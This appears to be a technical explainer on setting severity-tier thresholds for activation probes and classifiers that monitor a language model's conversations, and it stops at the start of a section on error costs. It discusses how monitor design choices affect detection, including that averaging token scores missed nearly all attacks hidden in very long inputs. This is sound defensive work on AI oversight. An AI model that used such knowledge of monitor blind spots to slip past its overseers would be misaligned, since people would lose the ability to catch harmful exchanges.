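# Setting per-category probe thresholds from policy severity tiers, and routing uncertain cases to further review

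## The policy, the probe and the decisions between them

A content policy is a written set of rules about what people may ask a language model to do and what the model may produce. It sorts violations by category, such as harassment or encouragement of self-harm, and by severity tier, which ranks a violation within its category from minor to grave. Each tier has its own response.

A widely used model handles far more conversations than people could read, so software sorts them first. One tool for this is the activation probe, a small classifier trained on the monitored model's internal activations, which are the numbers that model computes as it processes text. The probe gives each exchange between a user and the model a score, usually between 0 and 1. The score doesn't include a severity tier or an action, so someone has to set thresholds for each category. A threshold is a score at which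 the action changes, for example from allowing an exchange to sending it to a further check, or from a further check to stopping it.

Developers already use probes in this way. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) reports that its experiments informed the probes Google DeepMind runs against cyber misuse of Gemini. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes an Anthropic system that screens exchanges for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In a month-long trial on production traffic, the system's probe scored every exchange and passed about 5.5% to a larger classifier. The system as a whole marked 0.05% of all exchanges for refusal.

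### A small policy

Anthropic has published a set of tiers for cybersecurity requests to Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. It intends to block every prohibited use, such as writing ransomware. It also expects to block high-risk dual use, such as penetration testing, until it has better ways to limit access to known good actors. It allows many low-risk dual-use requests but blocks a large fraction of them, and it does not intend to block benign work such as debugging. The tiers consist of descriptions and examples and do not specify a score.

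The policy below is invented, and simpler. It has three categories and four tiers, with a row above them for permitted content.

| Tier | Action | Self-harm encouragement | Harassment | Cyberattack help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (permitted) | Pass | A user describes a low mood and asks where to find help | Sharp criticism of a politician's record | An explanation of how a past breach happened |
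| 1, minor | Log | A flippant joke about self-harm | A single crude insult | A list of tools that attackers favour |
| 2, moderate | Warn | A story that presents self-injury as a good way to cope | A string of demeaning messages to a private person | General advice on getting into someone else's account |
| 3, serious | Escalate | A text urging readers at large to harm themselves | A plan for a group to hound a named person | A working exploit, with no sign of permission to test the target |
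| 4, severe | Block | A message urging a particular person in crisis to end their life | A credible threat of violence | Ransomware that is ready to run |

Passing an exchange delivers it as usual. Logging delivers it and keeps a record, and warning delivers it with a notice to the user. Escalating holds the exchange until a person or a classifier that uses more compute has reviewed it. Blocking withholds the reply. An exchange from any tier can also be escalated if its score leaves real doubt, though the table doesn't show this use.

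All of this settles what to do once somebody knows the tier. The software starts from a number.

### What a probe computes

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer every token has its own list of numbers, often several thousand long. The simplest probe, a linear one, multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the products and a constant, and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

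$$s_t = \sigma(w^\top h_t + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $h_t$ is the list of activations at token $t$, $w$ is the list of weights, $b$ is the constant and $s_t$ is the token's score. To train the probe, a developer runs the model over labelled examples and adjusts $w$ and $b$, but not the model, until violating examples score high and permitted ones score low.

Running the probe adds almost no computation because the model already computes $h_t$ to answer. In an example from Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, a probe that reads every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) reports a roughly millionfold saving in computation over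 language-model monitors, and *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) repeats that figure for probes that screen requests to AI agents. The ratio depends on the monitor's size and the probe's design, but the probe's share of the computation is negligible in each case. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports about 1% extra compute for a whole system, including its larger classifier. The money goes on labelling, further checks and reviewers' time.

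A policy with several categories needs several scores, and one way to get them is to train a probe for each category. Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, did this for 55 kinds of harm, from employment scams to weapons, on a small Llama model. Their probes averaged 90% accuracy on held-out examples. On outside data, the researchers used the highest of the 55 scores as a single measure of harm, and average accuracy fell to 65%. Taking the highest score makes sense only if 0.7 from the scam probe means the same as 0.7 from the weapons probe, and separate training doesn't guarantee that. The researchers also found that at nearly every layer the 55 sets of weights lay almost along one line, so the probes may have picked up general harmfulness more than the particular category. Each category had only ten prompts, so it is hard to know how far this would hold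 for probes trained on more data.

### From token scores to one score per exchange

An exchange may run to thousands of tokens, each with its own score, but the policy requires one decision. The rule for combining these scores into one matters more than it seems.

In a 1,000-token input, 20 consecutive tokens might ask for something dangerous and score 0.95 while the rest score 0.02. The average score is about 0.04, which hides the request. The maximum is 0.95, but a single stray token could produce the same maximum in a harmless text. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, instead take the maximum of a moving average that weights the current token's score and the previous running value equally. One stray token raises that average only to about 0.49, while 20 in a row raise it to almost 0.95.

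Kramár and colleagues measured how this choice affects results on very long inputs, most of them code, with an average length of more than 900,000 tokens. A linear probe with plain averaging missed 99% of the attacks hidden in them. Taking the maximum of a moving average instead cut the misses to 1.7%, but raised the share of harmless long inputs flagged from 0.5% to 13.6%. A maximum over a million tokens is likely to be higher than a maximum over a thousand, and the team had chosen its thresholds on short inputs. The probe they selected for further work takes weighted averages inside a sliding window of ten tokens and keeps the highest. It missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless inputs.

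Averaging is sometimes the better choice. When McKenzie and colleagues looked for "high-stakes" conversations, those in which the model's output could lead to significant harm, the plain average and two weighted averages did best, probably because the stakes depended on the whole conversation. Averaging may also suit harassment that builds up over many messages, but it may work less well for a request for malware inside a long file. Each threshold is specific to the rule it was set for, so a developer who changes the rule needs to set a new threshold.

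### Counting the errors

Any threshold produces two kinds of error. In a hypothetical example, a harassment probe scores 100,000 exchanges, 200 of which violate the policy, and the system flags every exchange that scores above 0.5.

| | Violating | Permitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 170 | 998 | 1,168 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 98,802 | 98,832 |
| Total | 200 | 99,800 | 100,000 |

The base rate is the share of all traffic that violates the category, here 200 in 100,000, or 0.2%. The miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of violating content that goes unflagged, here 30 of 200, or 15%. The false positive rate is the share of permitted content that the system flags, here 998 of 99,800, or 1%. Together, the two error rates make up the threshold's operating point. If the developer raises the threshold to 0.9 without changing the probe, the system might flag 110 of the violations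 and 100 permitted exchanges, which would move the operating point to a miss rate of 45% and a false positive rate of 0.1%.

At a false positive rate of 1%, only 170 of the 1,168 flagged exchanges in the table are violations, about one in seven. Published probes have the same problem. The best probe of McKenzie and colleagues detected 43% of high-stakes cases at a false positive rate of 1%, and their best language-model monitor detected 55%. They conclude that neither could be used alone where a false positive directly affects a user.

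### Why 0.5 fails as a common threshold

Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a teaching page that uses a spam filter as its example, advises against the seemingly natural threshold of 0.5 when one kind of error is worse than the other or one class is much rarer. Categories in a content policy differ in how serious each kind of error is, how rare violations are, and how well a probe separates violations from other content.

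Categories differ most plainly in how much harm a miss can do. Letting working ransomware through may do far more damage than letting a crude insult through. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" in the cyber classifiers, a zone of probably benign requests that the company blocks anyway so as to miss fewer harmful ones. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than in any earlier launch. In a separate, later update, it changed its biology classifier to trigger on many fewer benign requests than at launch. Anthropic does not specify in these posts whether any of its safety classifiers are probes, but setting a boundary for each category is the same decision either way.

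The harm from a false block also varies, even within one category. When Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds for their cyber probes, they gave the false positive rate on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of the miss rate. Anthropic's margin makes the opposite trade-off. The difference may be partly because a request that Fable 5's classifiers block goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the user gets a weaker answer instead of none.

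The right response to a flag also depends on how often the category is violated. At the error rates in the table, the system misses 15% of violations and flags 1% of permitted exchanges. If 2% of 100,000 exchanges violate one category, the system flags 1,700 violations and 980 permitted exchanges, so nearly two flags in three are right. If only 0.02% violate another, it flags 17 violations and about 1,000 permitted exchanges, so roughly one flag in sixty is right. An automatic block might be defensible in the first category, but in the second it would fall almost entirely on people who had done nothing wrong.

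Separation is harder to judge from outside because it depends on what the permitted content near a category looks like. Harmless cybersecurity questions, for example, resemble attacks. At a single threshold, the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected flagged 0.7% of ordinary short requests and 6.7% of harmless security questions. It missed 8.6% of short attacks and 26% of those that unfolded over several turns. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) reports a far worse case, in which a threshold set on broad data and carried over unchanged blocked 69 of 70 harmless requests on the same topics as harmful ones. So even a threshold for one category averages over quite different kinds of traffic, and a single threshold for all categories does so more crudely.

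### How likely and how bad

When a developer trains a probe on yes-or-no labels, its score bears on whether an exchange violates the policy, not on how much harm the violation would do. It is therefore a mistake to read a high score as a severe violation. A blatant insult can score 0.98 and still be tier 1, while a veiled message that may be a threat on someone's life can score 0.3 and, if it is a threat, belong to tier 4.

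Google's *Safety settings*, part of the Gemini API documentation, illustrates the difference between probability and severity with two sentences, "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up". The first might be more likely to count as unsafe, but a reader might find the second more severe. The Gemini API's filters block on probability alone, with a threshold for each category. Google's *Safety and content filters* describes how its cloud platform gives each category separate probability and severity scores, either of which can be high while the other is low. In one sample output, a response scores 0.95 for the probability of dangerous content and 0.43 for its severity. By default, the platform's API blocks content when either score reaches the customer's chosen level.

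Dividing the score range from 0 to 1 into four bands is therefore the wrong way to assign the four severity tiers. Scores may rise with severity because serious violations are often obvious, but training on yes-or-no labels does not ensure this. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), whose probes did well on three benchmarks of harmful content, lists its yes-or-no labels as a limitation and notes that real deployments may need finer risk scores. Severity can be built into the labels or into the losses used to set the threshold. For example, a 5% chance of a violation that does 200 units of harm has an expected loss of 10 units, while a near-certain violation that does one unit has an expected loss of about 1, so the less likely violation may warrant the stronger response.

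The steps are done in order because they depend on one another. First, people label example exchanges by category and, where it matters, by tier, or they check labels produced by a language model. The policy owners then decide how serious the two possible errors are in each category, giving one weight to passing a violation of each tier and another to blocking permitted content. Next, the developer calibrates the probe's scores so that, for example, about 20% of the live-traffic exchanges given a probability of 20% really are violations. The developer uses the weights and probabilities to set a pass threshold and a block threshold. Exchanges that score between the two fall in the escalation band and go to a language-model classifier. Some cases will need a person, so the developer has to plan how many the reviewers can read and which ones should reach them. Finally, the developer tests the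 system on data not used to set the thresholds, and keeps testing after release because traffic changes.

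## Labelling by severity tier or by a yes-or-no rule

A person labelling a harassing message can record either that it violates the policy or which severity tier it belongs to. Anything in tier 1 or above is a violation, so the yes-or-no label can be worked out from the tier later. If the person records only a yes, someone has to read the message again to assign a tier.

### What a yes-or-no label leaves out

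Let $y$ be the tier of an exchange, with 0 for permitted content and 1 to 4 for the tiers of the policy above. A yes-or-no rule replaces $y$ with a label $z$, which equals 1 if $y \ge 1$ and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the probe's weights to make the average of this loss as small as possible, where $s$ is the score:

$$L = -\big[z\log s + (1-z)\log(1-s)\big]$$

Among exchanges with the same activations $h$, the score with the lowest average loss is the share that violate the policy. If $p_k$ is the share in tier $k$, then

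$$s(h) = P(y \ge 1 \mid h) = p_1 + p_2 + p_3 + p_4$$

The score depends only on the combined probability of the violating tiers. If nine in ten similar exchanges belong to tier 1 and the tenth is permitted, the ideal score is 0.9. It would also be 0.9 if the nine belonged to tier 4, so a high score does not by itself indicate a severe violation.

Text classifiers trained on yes-or-no labels show the effect. *BingoGuard* (Yin, Laban and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test set of 988 model responses with human-checked severity levels. The average probability of "unsafe" from two existing classifiers, LlamaGuard3 and MD-Judge, did not rise steadily with severity, and LlamaGuard3's average was above 0.9 at every level. The set has several responses to each of 279 queries. LlamaGuard3's probabilities ranked the responses in the wrong order of severity for 56 queries, and MD-Judge's did so for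 70. The paper's own classifier, also called BingoGuard, got the order wrong for 80, even though its training included severity levels. It learned those levels as a separate task, which may be why its "unsafe" probability didn't reflect them.

A yes-or-no label also fixes how severe a response must be to count as harmful. BingoGuard flagged 97% of the most severe responses and 19% of the mildest. Its developers had left the mildest level out of its yes-or-no training because including it hurt results on other benchmarks, perhaps because those benchmarks' policies treat such responses as safe.

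Moving the line between safe and unsafe can change the measured rate of harm much more in one category than in another. In *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026) had eight annotators rate 1,500 generated images for five kinds of harm, as none, mild, moderate or extreme. The researchers counted "mild" as unsafe and found harmful stereotypes in 43.6% of the images made from stereotype prompts. If "mild" counts as safe, the figure falls to 32.0%. For gore, the same change only lowers the figure from 89.2% to 85.2%, because few of those images were rated mild. These figures can be recalculated from the four-point ratings but not from yes-or-no labels, which don't record which images were mild.

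Developers sometimes have a finer scale but reduce it to a yes-or-no label. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) scored responses from 0 to 1 with a toxicity classifier, then labelled everything at 0.5 or above as toxic to train its probes. A response at 0.51 therefore got the same label as one at 0.99 and the opposite label from one at 0.49. However, because the original scores came from a classifier, they may have measured confidence rather than severity.

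### Changing strictness by moving the threshold

If a yes-or-no classifier's score tracked severity, a platform could relax its rules by raising one threshold. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on text classifiers with a benchmark called FlexBench. It has 2,000 prompts and 2,000 prompt-response pairs in seven risk categories, and annotators placed each item in one of five tiers: benign, low, moderate, high or extreme. The benchmark applies three rules to the same items. The strict rule treats only benign items as safe, the moderate rule also allows low items, and the loose rule allows benign, low and moderate items.

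For classifiers that answer "safe" or "unsafe", the researchers used validation data to choose a separate threshold for each rule. For BingoGuard, they chose a cut-off among its severity levels. They gave general-purpose models such as GPT-5 a written version of each rule. They measured F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flags that are right) and recall (the share of unsafe items the classifier catches).

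| F1, % | Prompts, strict | Prompts, moderate | Prompts, loose | Responses, strict | Responses, moderate | Responses, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 83.0 | 75.2 | 67.1 | 69.2 | 81.2 | 79.5 |
| BingoGuard | 81.8 | 72.5 | 68.3 | 74.8 | 78.4 | 76.6 |
| GPT-5 | 71.0 | 77.6 | 71.3 | 74.1 | 81.3 | 76.9 |
| FlexGuard, rubric cut-offs | 80.6 | 83.6 | 76.6 | 75.8 | 83.2 | 77.0 |
| FlexGuard, tuned cut-offs | 84.0 | 83.1 | 78.3 | 75.8 | 82.7 | 82.4 |

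On prompts, Qwen3Guard's F1 was 19.2% lower in relative terms under the loose rule than under the strict one, even with a new threshold for each rule. BingoGuard's was 16.5% lower.

Part of that fall comes from the benchmark's composition. Half of the items are benign and the other four tiers share the rest equally, so the unsafe share is 50% under the strict rule, 37.5% under the moderate rule and 25% under the loose one. F1 drops as unsafe items become rarer, even if the error rates don't change. A classifier that catches 80% of unsafe items and flags 10% of safe ones has an F1 of 84.2 when half the items are unsafe and 76.2 when a quarter are, a relative drop of 9.5%. One that flags everything gets 66.7 under the strict rule and 54.5 under the moderate rule. WildGuard, another classifier in the comparison, got exactly these scores on responses, so its tuned thresholds were probably flagging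 every item. The changing share cannot explain all of the instability, because Qwen3Guard's score on responses was lowest under the strict rule, where unsafe items are most common.

Even one extra label gives a platform some room to adjust. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a middle label, "Controversial", for content that may be safe or unsafe depending on context or policy. A platform can count this content as either. In the comparison by Ding and colleagues, the better choice differed between two public benchmarks. Counting it as safe gave a higher F1 on ToxicChat prompts (81.3 against 63.8), while counting it as unsafe gave a higher F1 on Aegis 2.0 prompts (86.2 against 82.4).

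### What severity labels added

FlexGuard, the researchers' own classifier, is an 8-billion-parameter language model that returns a category and a risk score from 0 to 100. A larger language model assigned its training scores using a written rubric that gives each of the five tiers 20 points of the scale. The rubric therefore implies cut-offs of 20, 40 and 60 for the strict, moderate and loose rules. The alternative is to try every cut-off on labelled validation data and keep the one with the highest F1.

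Tuning raised the average F1 from 80.3 to 81.8 on prompts and from 78.7 to 80.3 on responses. All the gain on responses came from the loose rule. Under the moderate rule, the tuned cut-offs did slightly worse than a cut-off of 40. A developer with no validation data would lose little by starting from the rubric's cut-offs.

With tuned cut-offs, FlexGuard's average was 4.5 points above the best competitor's on prompts and 2.9 points above that of GPT-5, the best competitor on responses. The response margin is 3.7% in relative terms, although the paper's text gives it as 9.64%. FlexGuard's results still vary with strictness. On responses, its worst result was 8.3% below its best, compared with 4.5% for BingoGuard, but its worst result was still a point higher than BingoGuard's.

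For someone choosing labels, the more useful evidence is a set of trials in which Ding and colleagues trained the classifier with parts of the method missing. With yes-or-no labels alone, it averaged 64.3 on prompts and 64.6 on responses. They then turned the same labels into continuous targets by drawing random low scores for safe items and random high scores for unsafe ones, and the averages were 64.6 and 58.5. A continuous output was no help by itself. Training on the rubric's scores raised the response average to 75.3. (The prompt average printed for that version is lower than its own worst result, so it must be an error.)

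The researchers then adjusted the rubric's scores to agree with the datasets' original yes-or-no labels, which brought the averages to 77.9 and 77.7. Reinforcement learning, with a reward for predicting a score close to the target, produced the final system and raised the averages to 81.8 and 80.3. When the reward covered only the category, the averages fell to 69.7 and 65.8.

The adjustment compresses the scores of safe items into the range from 0 to 40 and those of unsafe items into the range from 40 to 100. As a side effect, an unsafe item that the larger model scored at 50 moves to 70, a whole tier higher.

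FlexGuard also had an advantage on FlexBench because its training scores and the benchmark's labels came from the same kind of rubric. On public benchmarks with yes-or-no labels, it averaged 84.0 on prompts, slightly below BingoGuard's 84.4, and 88.3 on responses, compared with 87.6 for the better Qwen3Guard setting. Yin and colleagues found that leaving severity out of BingoGuard's training changed its yes-or-no results by less than half a point. In these two systems, severity labels mattered for telling tiers apart but made little difference to yes-or-no detection.

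### Cutting an existing score into tiers

A developer who has a score but no tier labels might try to divide the score into bands. Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026) did this in *Beyond the Flag* with self-harm scores from OpenAI's moderation service. A psychiatrist sorted 516 posts from r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum for people in crisis, into four ascending levels: indicator (the post mentions suicide but shows no sign of personal risk), ideation, behaviour and attempt. The researchers took the higher of two self-harm scores for each post and set cuts at 0.10, 0.35 and 0.70, which they chose by looking at how the scores were distributed at each level. The scores for ideation and behaviour overlapped so much that no fixed cut cleanly separated neighbouring levels.

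The cuts on the moderation score separated the lower two levels from the upper two with an F1 of 0.85. Averaged over the four levels with equal weight, their F1 was only 0.377, compared with 0.238 for random guessing. A weighted mix of three scores did slightly better, with 0.86 on the single split and 0.395 on the four levels, but it placed 69 of the 123 behaviour posts and 21 of the 54 ideation posts in the attempt level. Claude Haiku 4.5, with the psychiatrist's definitions in its prompt, did slightly worse than the moderation score on the single split (0.836) but much better on the four levels (0.562).

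The comparison isn't quite fair to the moderation service. Krishnan and colleagues set the cuts by eye, and a systematic search on separate data might improve them. The psychiatrist who labelled the posts also wrote the prompt for the language models. The levels grade the risk to the person writing, whereas a content policy usually grades what a text encourages or enables. Still, the cuts did not carry over well to 405 short statements written by a clinician. The F1 for the single split fell to between 0.40 and 0.43 because the service rated many low-risk statements as high-risk.

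### Writing tiers that people can apply

If the tiers have to come from labellers, the labellers need to know what separates one tier from the next. Yin and colleagues wrote separate severity rubrics for 11 topics, among them weapons, self-harm, privacy invasion, misinformation and profanity. Each topic has a safe level 0 and four levels of harm. Seven dimensions guide the levels:

- whether the intention is educational or malicious
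- whether the response discusses, instructs or endorses
- whether it affects individuals or whole groups
- whether the harm depends on context
- whether it reports facts or gives opinions
- whether it warns against the harm, stays neutral or supports it
- whether it is graphic

For privacy invasion, discussing the subject is level 1, general instructions are level 2, detailed instructions are level 3 and instructions someone could act on immediately are level 4. The target of the harm also changes from an individual at level 3 to a group at level 4. A rubric like this needs a rule for cases where the type of instructions and the number of people harmed point to different levels, such as detailed but not immediately usable instructions for exposing a whole community.

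The team drew partly on industry guidelines, including those for Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety, a commercial moderation service that reports a severity level for each category. A developer can use such a scale, but its levels will match the policy's tiers only if both divide severity at the same points.

Even with a good rubric, people disagree more about severity than about whether something is harmful. *DisaBench* (2026), which covers harms to disabled people, measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.63 for harmfulness and between 0.43 and 0.56 for aspects of severity. The four raters ranked the categories in almost the same order, but some gave higher harmfulness ratings than others, with medians ranging from 2 to 4.

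Most disagreements seem to be between neighbouring tiers. Six annotators labelled 200 responses from BingoGuard's test set, with at least three annotators per response. Ordinal alpha, which treats a near miss as a smaller error, was 0.67, while a measure that treats all mismatches alike was 0.53. When three psychiatrists independently relabelled 20 of the suicide-risk posts, no two differed by more than one level on any post.

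Agreement also depends on the category. In the image study, Giakoumoglou and colleagues report agreement of about 0.85 for gore and for sexual content but about 0.61 for hate speech, which depends more on context and coded symbols. A policy might reasonably have four tiers for gore and only two for hate speech. Some disagreement is systematic. *PluriHarms* (2026) collected 15,000 ratings of 150 prompts from 100 people and found that traits such as education and experience of toxicity help explain who disagrees. Adding votes from similar people would not remove this kind of disagreement.

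### Labels from language models

Language models can speed up tier labelling. On FlexBench, a model proposed each label and people checked it, which raised output from about 25 items per annotator-hour to 90. To choose a model for labelling FlexGuard's training data, Ding and colleagues compared three models' labels with those of people who labelled 1,000 items from scratch. The best model, Doubao-1.6-Pro, chose the same label as the human for 69.9% of prompts and 63.2% of responses, and GPT-5 did so for just over half. Although the chosen model often got the exact tier wrong, it ordered items well, and its scores had a rank correlation of more than 0.8 with the human tiers.

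Agreement among models can hide a shared mistake. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) had three leading models grade attacks on AI agents that use tools. The models agreed closely (alpha = 0.91), but all three assigned level 4 to every attack that belonged to level 6, the level for escalation. A probe trained on such labels would have no examples of level 6.

A small set of human labels can help correct such errors, but only with the right kind of correction. Suppose a model gives tier probabilities $q$, and $\pi$ holds the overall share of each tier. The usual correction mixes the two, with a single number $\beta$ for the model's reliability:

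$$\hat p = \beta q + (1-\beta)\pi$$

*CORDIAL* (2026) points out that this can't move a label to a neighbouring tier. If the model is certain of tier 3 when the truth is tier 4, the formula gives tier 4 a probability of $(1-\beta)\pi_4$, which is never more than its overall share. The paper instead estimates a table $T(z \mid y)$, the probability that the true tier is $z$ when the model chooses $y$, and computes

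$$\hat p(z) = \sum_y T(z \mid y)\,q(y)$$

If people find that half of the model's tier 3 labels should be tier 4, the table can reflect that. But it can't show which ones, so people would need to read the cases labelled tier 3 if the difference matters.

### Four ways to train a probe on tiers

Once the labels exist, the simplest method is to choose one tier $k$ and train an ordinary probe to separate that tier and everything above it from everything below:

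$$P(y \ge k \mid h) = \sigma(w^\top h + b)$$

With $k = 3$, for example, moderate harassment counts as a negative, as permitted content does. The training set should include plenty of it, since the probe is most likely to get these cases wrong. If the labellers recorded only whether each example was "tier 3 or above", lowering the cutoff to tier 2 later would require labelling the data again.

Eibe Frank and Mark Hall proposed a way to keep all the tiers in 2001. It trains one yes-or-no classifier for each question of the form "is this at least tier $k$?", each with its own weights:

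$$s_k = \sigma(w_k^\top h + b_k), \qquad P(y = k \mid h) = s_k - s_{k+1}$$

Here $s_0 = 1$ and $s_5 = 0$. If the four probes return 0.90, 0.55, 0.20 and 0.05, the probabilities are 0.10 for permitted content and 0.35, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.05 for the four tiers.

The probes' outputs can be inconsistent. If they are 0.90, 0.40, 0.55 and 0.05, the exchange appears more likely to reach tier 3 than tier 2, and the subtraction gives tier 2 a probability of −0.15. One fix is to replace the two conflicting values with their average, 0.475. Isotonic regression does the same for longer runs of conflicting values. A more cautious fix is to raise 0.40 to 0.55. Lowering 0.55 to 0.40 instead would send fewer exchanges to the serious tiers. If such conflicts are frequent, one of the probes probably has too few examples.

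A proportional-odds model rules out these conflicts. It uses a single set of weights and gives each tier its own cut-point $\theta_k$:

$$P(y \ge k \mid h) = \sigma(w^\top h - \theta_k), \qquad \theta_1 < \theta_2 < \theta_3 < \theta_4$$

Suppose $w^\top h$ is 1 and the cut-points are −1, 0.5, 2 and 3.5. The probabilities of reaching each tier are then 0.88, 0.62, 0.27 and 0.08. The probability is always lower for a higher tier. The model is called "proportional odds" because a given change in $w^\top h$ multiplies the odds of reaching every tier by the same factor.

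Sharing the weights reduces the amount of training data needed. For a model with 4,096 activations per token, such as the Llama model in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, four separate probes have 16,388 parameters and a proportional-odds probe has 4,100. *Few-Shot Ordinal Learning for Day-Wise Freshness Estimation with Hyperspectral Fish Images* (2026), which grades fish by days in storage, uses shared weights because unconstrained thresholds overfit and can fall out of order when there are few labels.

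Labelling by severity tier assumes that tiers differ only in degree. If a crude insult and a credible threat differ in kind, one direction may not separate both of them from the tiers in between. *Differentiable Fuzzy Inference Layer* (2026) reports a failure of this sort on a task with eight ordered amounts. A model with shared weights got "none" and "all" right more than 83% of the time but "some" only 7%, and doubling the size of the language model raised accuracy on "some" only to 11%. The paper attributes the failure to the shared weights. Classifiers that gave each amount its own output did better on the middle amounts.

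The same model can allow for strict and lenient labellers. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) analysed 82,256 harm ratings on a five-point scale with a version of it that includes a term for each annotator. Applied to a probe, with $u_j$ for the strictness of labeller $j$, it becomes

$$P(y_{ij} \ge k) = \sigma(w^\top h_i + u_j - \theta_k)$$

The developer estimates $u_j$ during training and sets it to zero when scoring live traffic. The cut-points then reflect a typical labeller, as long as the labellers saw overlapping or comparable sets of exchanges.

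The remaining method is regression, which predicts a number directly and minimises the squared error:

$$\hat r = w^\top h + b, \qquad L = (r - \hat r)^2$$

Plain regression on the tier numbers 0 to 4 treats every step between tiers as equally large. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026), which compares kinds of probe on levels of language proficiency, notes that ordinal regression does not need this assumption. Plain regression also combines uncertainty and severity in one number. An exchange with an even chance of being permitted or tier 4 has an expected tier of 2, the same as one that is certainly tier 2, although the first may need a reviewer and the second only a warning.

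A richer risk score can replace the tier numbers. *SciHazard* (2026) scores answers to hazardous scientific questions as

$$S = H \cdot R \cdot \frac{E + N}{8}$$

where $H$ is the hazard level of the question from 1 to 5, $R$ is 0 if the model refused and 1 otherwise, and $E$ and $N$ rate from 1 to 4 how usable the answer is and how much risk it adds. A vague answer to a question at the highest hazard level, with $E$ and $N$ both 1, scores 1.25. So does a fairly usable answer to a level 2 question, with $E = 3$ and $N = 2$. A developer who trains on this score has accepted that the two deserve the same treatment.

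| Method | Labels needed | Adjustable numbers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One probe at a chosen tier | Yes or no for that tier, with many near misses | 4,097 | A new line may need new labels |
| One probe for each "at least tier k" question | Tiers, with enough examples on both sides of every line | 16,388 | Answers can fall out of order |
| One direction with several cut-points | Tiers, though fewer examples of each may do | 4,100 | Middle tiers suffer if tiers differ in kind |
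| Regression on a risk score | A number for every exchange | 4,097 | Doubt and moderate severity can look the same |

### Ordinal probes on activations

Published harm probes mostly use yes-or-no labels. No study appears to have trained an ordinal probe on a text model's activations using a content policy's severity tiers as labels, so the argument for doing so relies on related work.

The closest system screens images and conversations about images. In *SafeAtlas-VL*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) first trained a model to judge safety, then froze it and fitted a head with four ordered cut-points to its hidden states. They defined each cut-point as the previous one plus a positive amount, which keeps them in order. They also softened the labels by spreading some of each label's weight to nearby levels. With a spread of one level, a label of 3 on the five-level scale puts 40% of its weight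 on level 3, 24% each on levels 2 and 4, and 5% each on levels 1 and 5.

The largest version predicted the exact level 71.5% of the time and was within one level 96.6% of the time. The researchers also converted its output to a score from 0 to 100 and asked people which of two items was riskier. For pairs less than 5 points apart, people's choices matched the order of the scores 34% of the time, and ties were common. Agreement rose to 53% for gaps of 5 to 15 points and 87% for gaps of 15 to 30. A difference of a few points on such a scale is therefore weak evidence of which item is worse.

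These levels are not quite severity tiers, because for requests and responses Wang and colleagues derived them from the verdicts of three safety classifiers. The top level means that all three judged the item unsafe, and the middle levels mean that they disagreed. A mild but obvious violation could therefore be placed in the top level. Training on the five levels also improved yes-or-no detection, which training on BingoGuard's severity labels did not, perhaps because the five levels recorded which labels were doubtful. The head reads a model trained for moderation, whereas an activation probe normally reads the model serving the user.

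Other studies suggest that model activations contain ordered information. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Ordinal Evidence, Misaligned Outputs*, trained linear probes on the activations of models that process images, using labels for age group, stage of diabetic eye disease, the date of a photograph and aesthetic quality. The best probe's rank correlation with the true order was 0.938, for age. For eye disease, the correlation was only 0.255 to 0.365 with a neutral prompt, and about 0.76 when the prompt described the grading scale. A probe on live traffic runs on whatever the user and the model write, without a description of the policy's tiers, so the lower figures may be the better guide.

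Severity may also need its own direction, separate from the one for whether something violates a policy. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) fitted one direction for whether a medical claim is true and another for the strength of the evidence behind it, on a four-level scale. Nobody seems to have tested a similar separation with harm tiers.

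It is also unclear whether one severity direction works for every category. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found that the direction from harmless to harmful requests differs between categories, most clearly in newer models such as Qwen2 and Llama 3, but the 55 probes of Shah and colleagues lay almost along one line. Each category should at least have its own cut-points, and a category with enough examples should also have its own weights.

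### When a yes-or-no label is enough

Some categories have only a top tier. If a policy blocks all help with building a chemical weapon, grading the help from 1 to 4 would not change any decision, and the labellers' time is better spent on more examples near the line between permitted chemistry and violations. The same applies when a category has several tiers but they all lead to the same action.

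Scarce examples can also make finer labels useless in training. In the suicide-risk study, only 54 of the 516 posts belonged to the ideation level. Krishnan and colleagues trained two simple text classifiers on word frequencies, and neither ever predicted that level, even though one had the second-highest overall accuracy in the main comparison. A classifier may likewise never predict a severe tier that has only 30 known cases.

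A useful compromise between one label and four is to train two probes, one for any violation and one for tier 3 or above. Under the invented policy, the system holds or blocks an exchange only from tier 3 upwards, so these two probes would cover the decision that affects users most. Labellers can still record all four tiers where they can agree on them, because the developer can merge tiers at any time.

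## Turning severity tiers into error costs and thresholds

A developer with good labels and a calibrated probe may know that an exchange has a 4% chance of being a credible threat, but not whether that is high enough to block it. The answer depends on how much worse it is to deliver a threat than to withhold a harmless reply, so the developer needs to assign error costs to each tier before setting its threshold.

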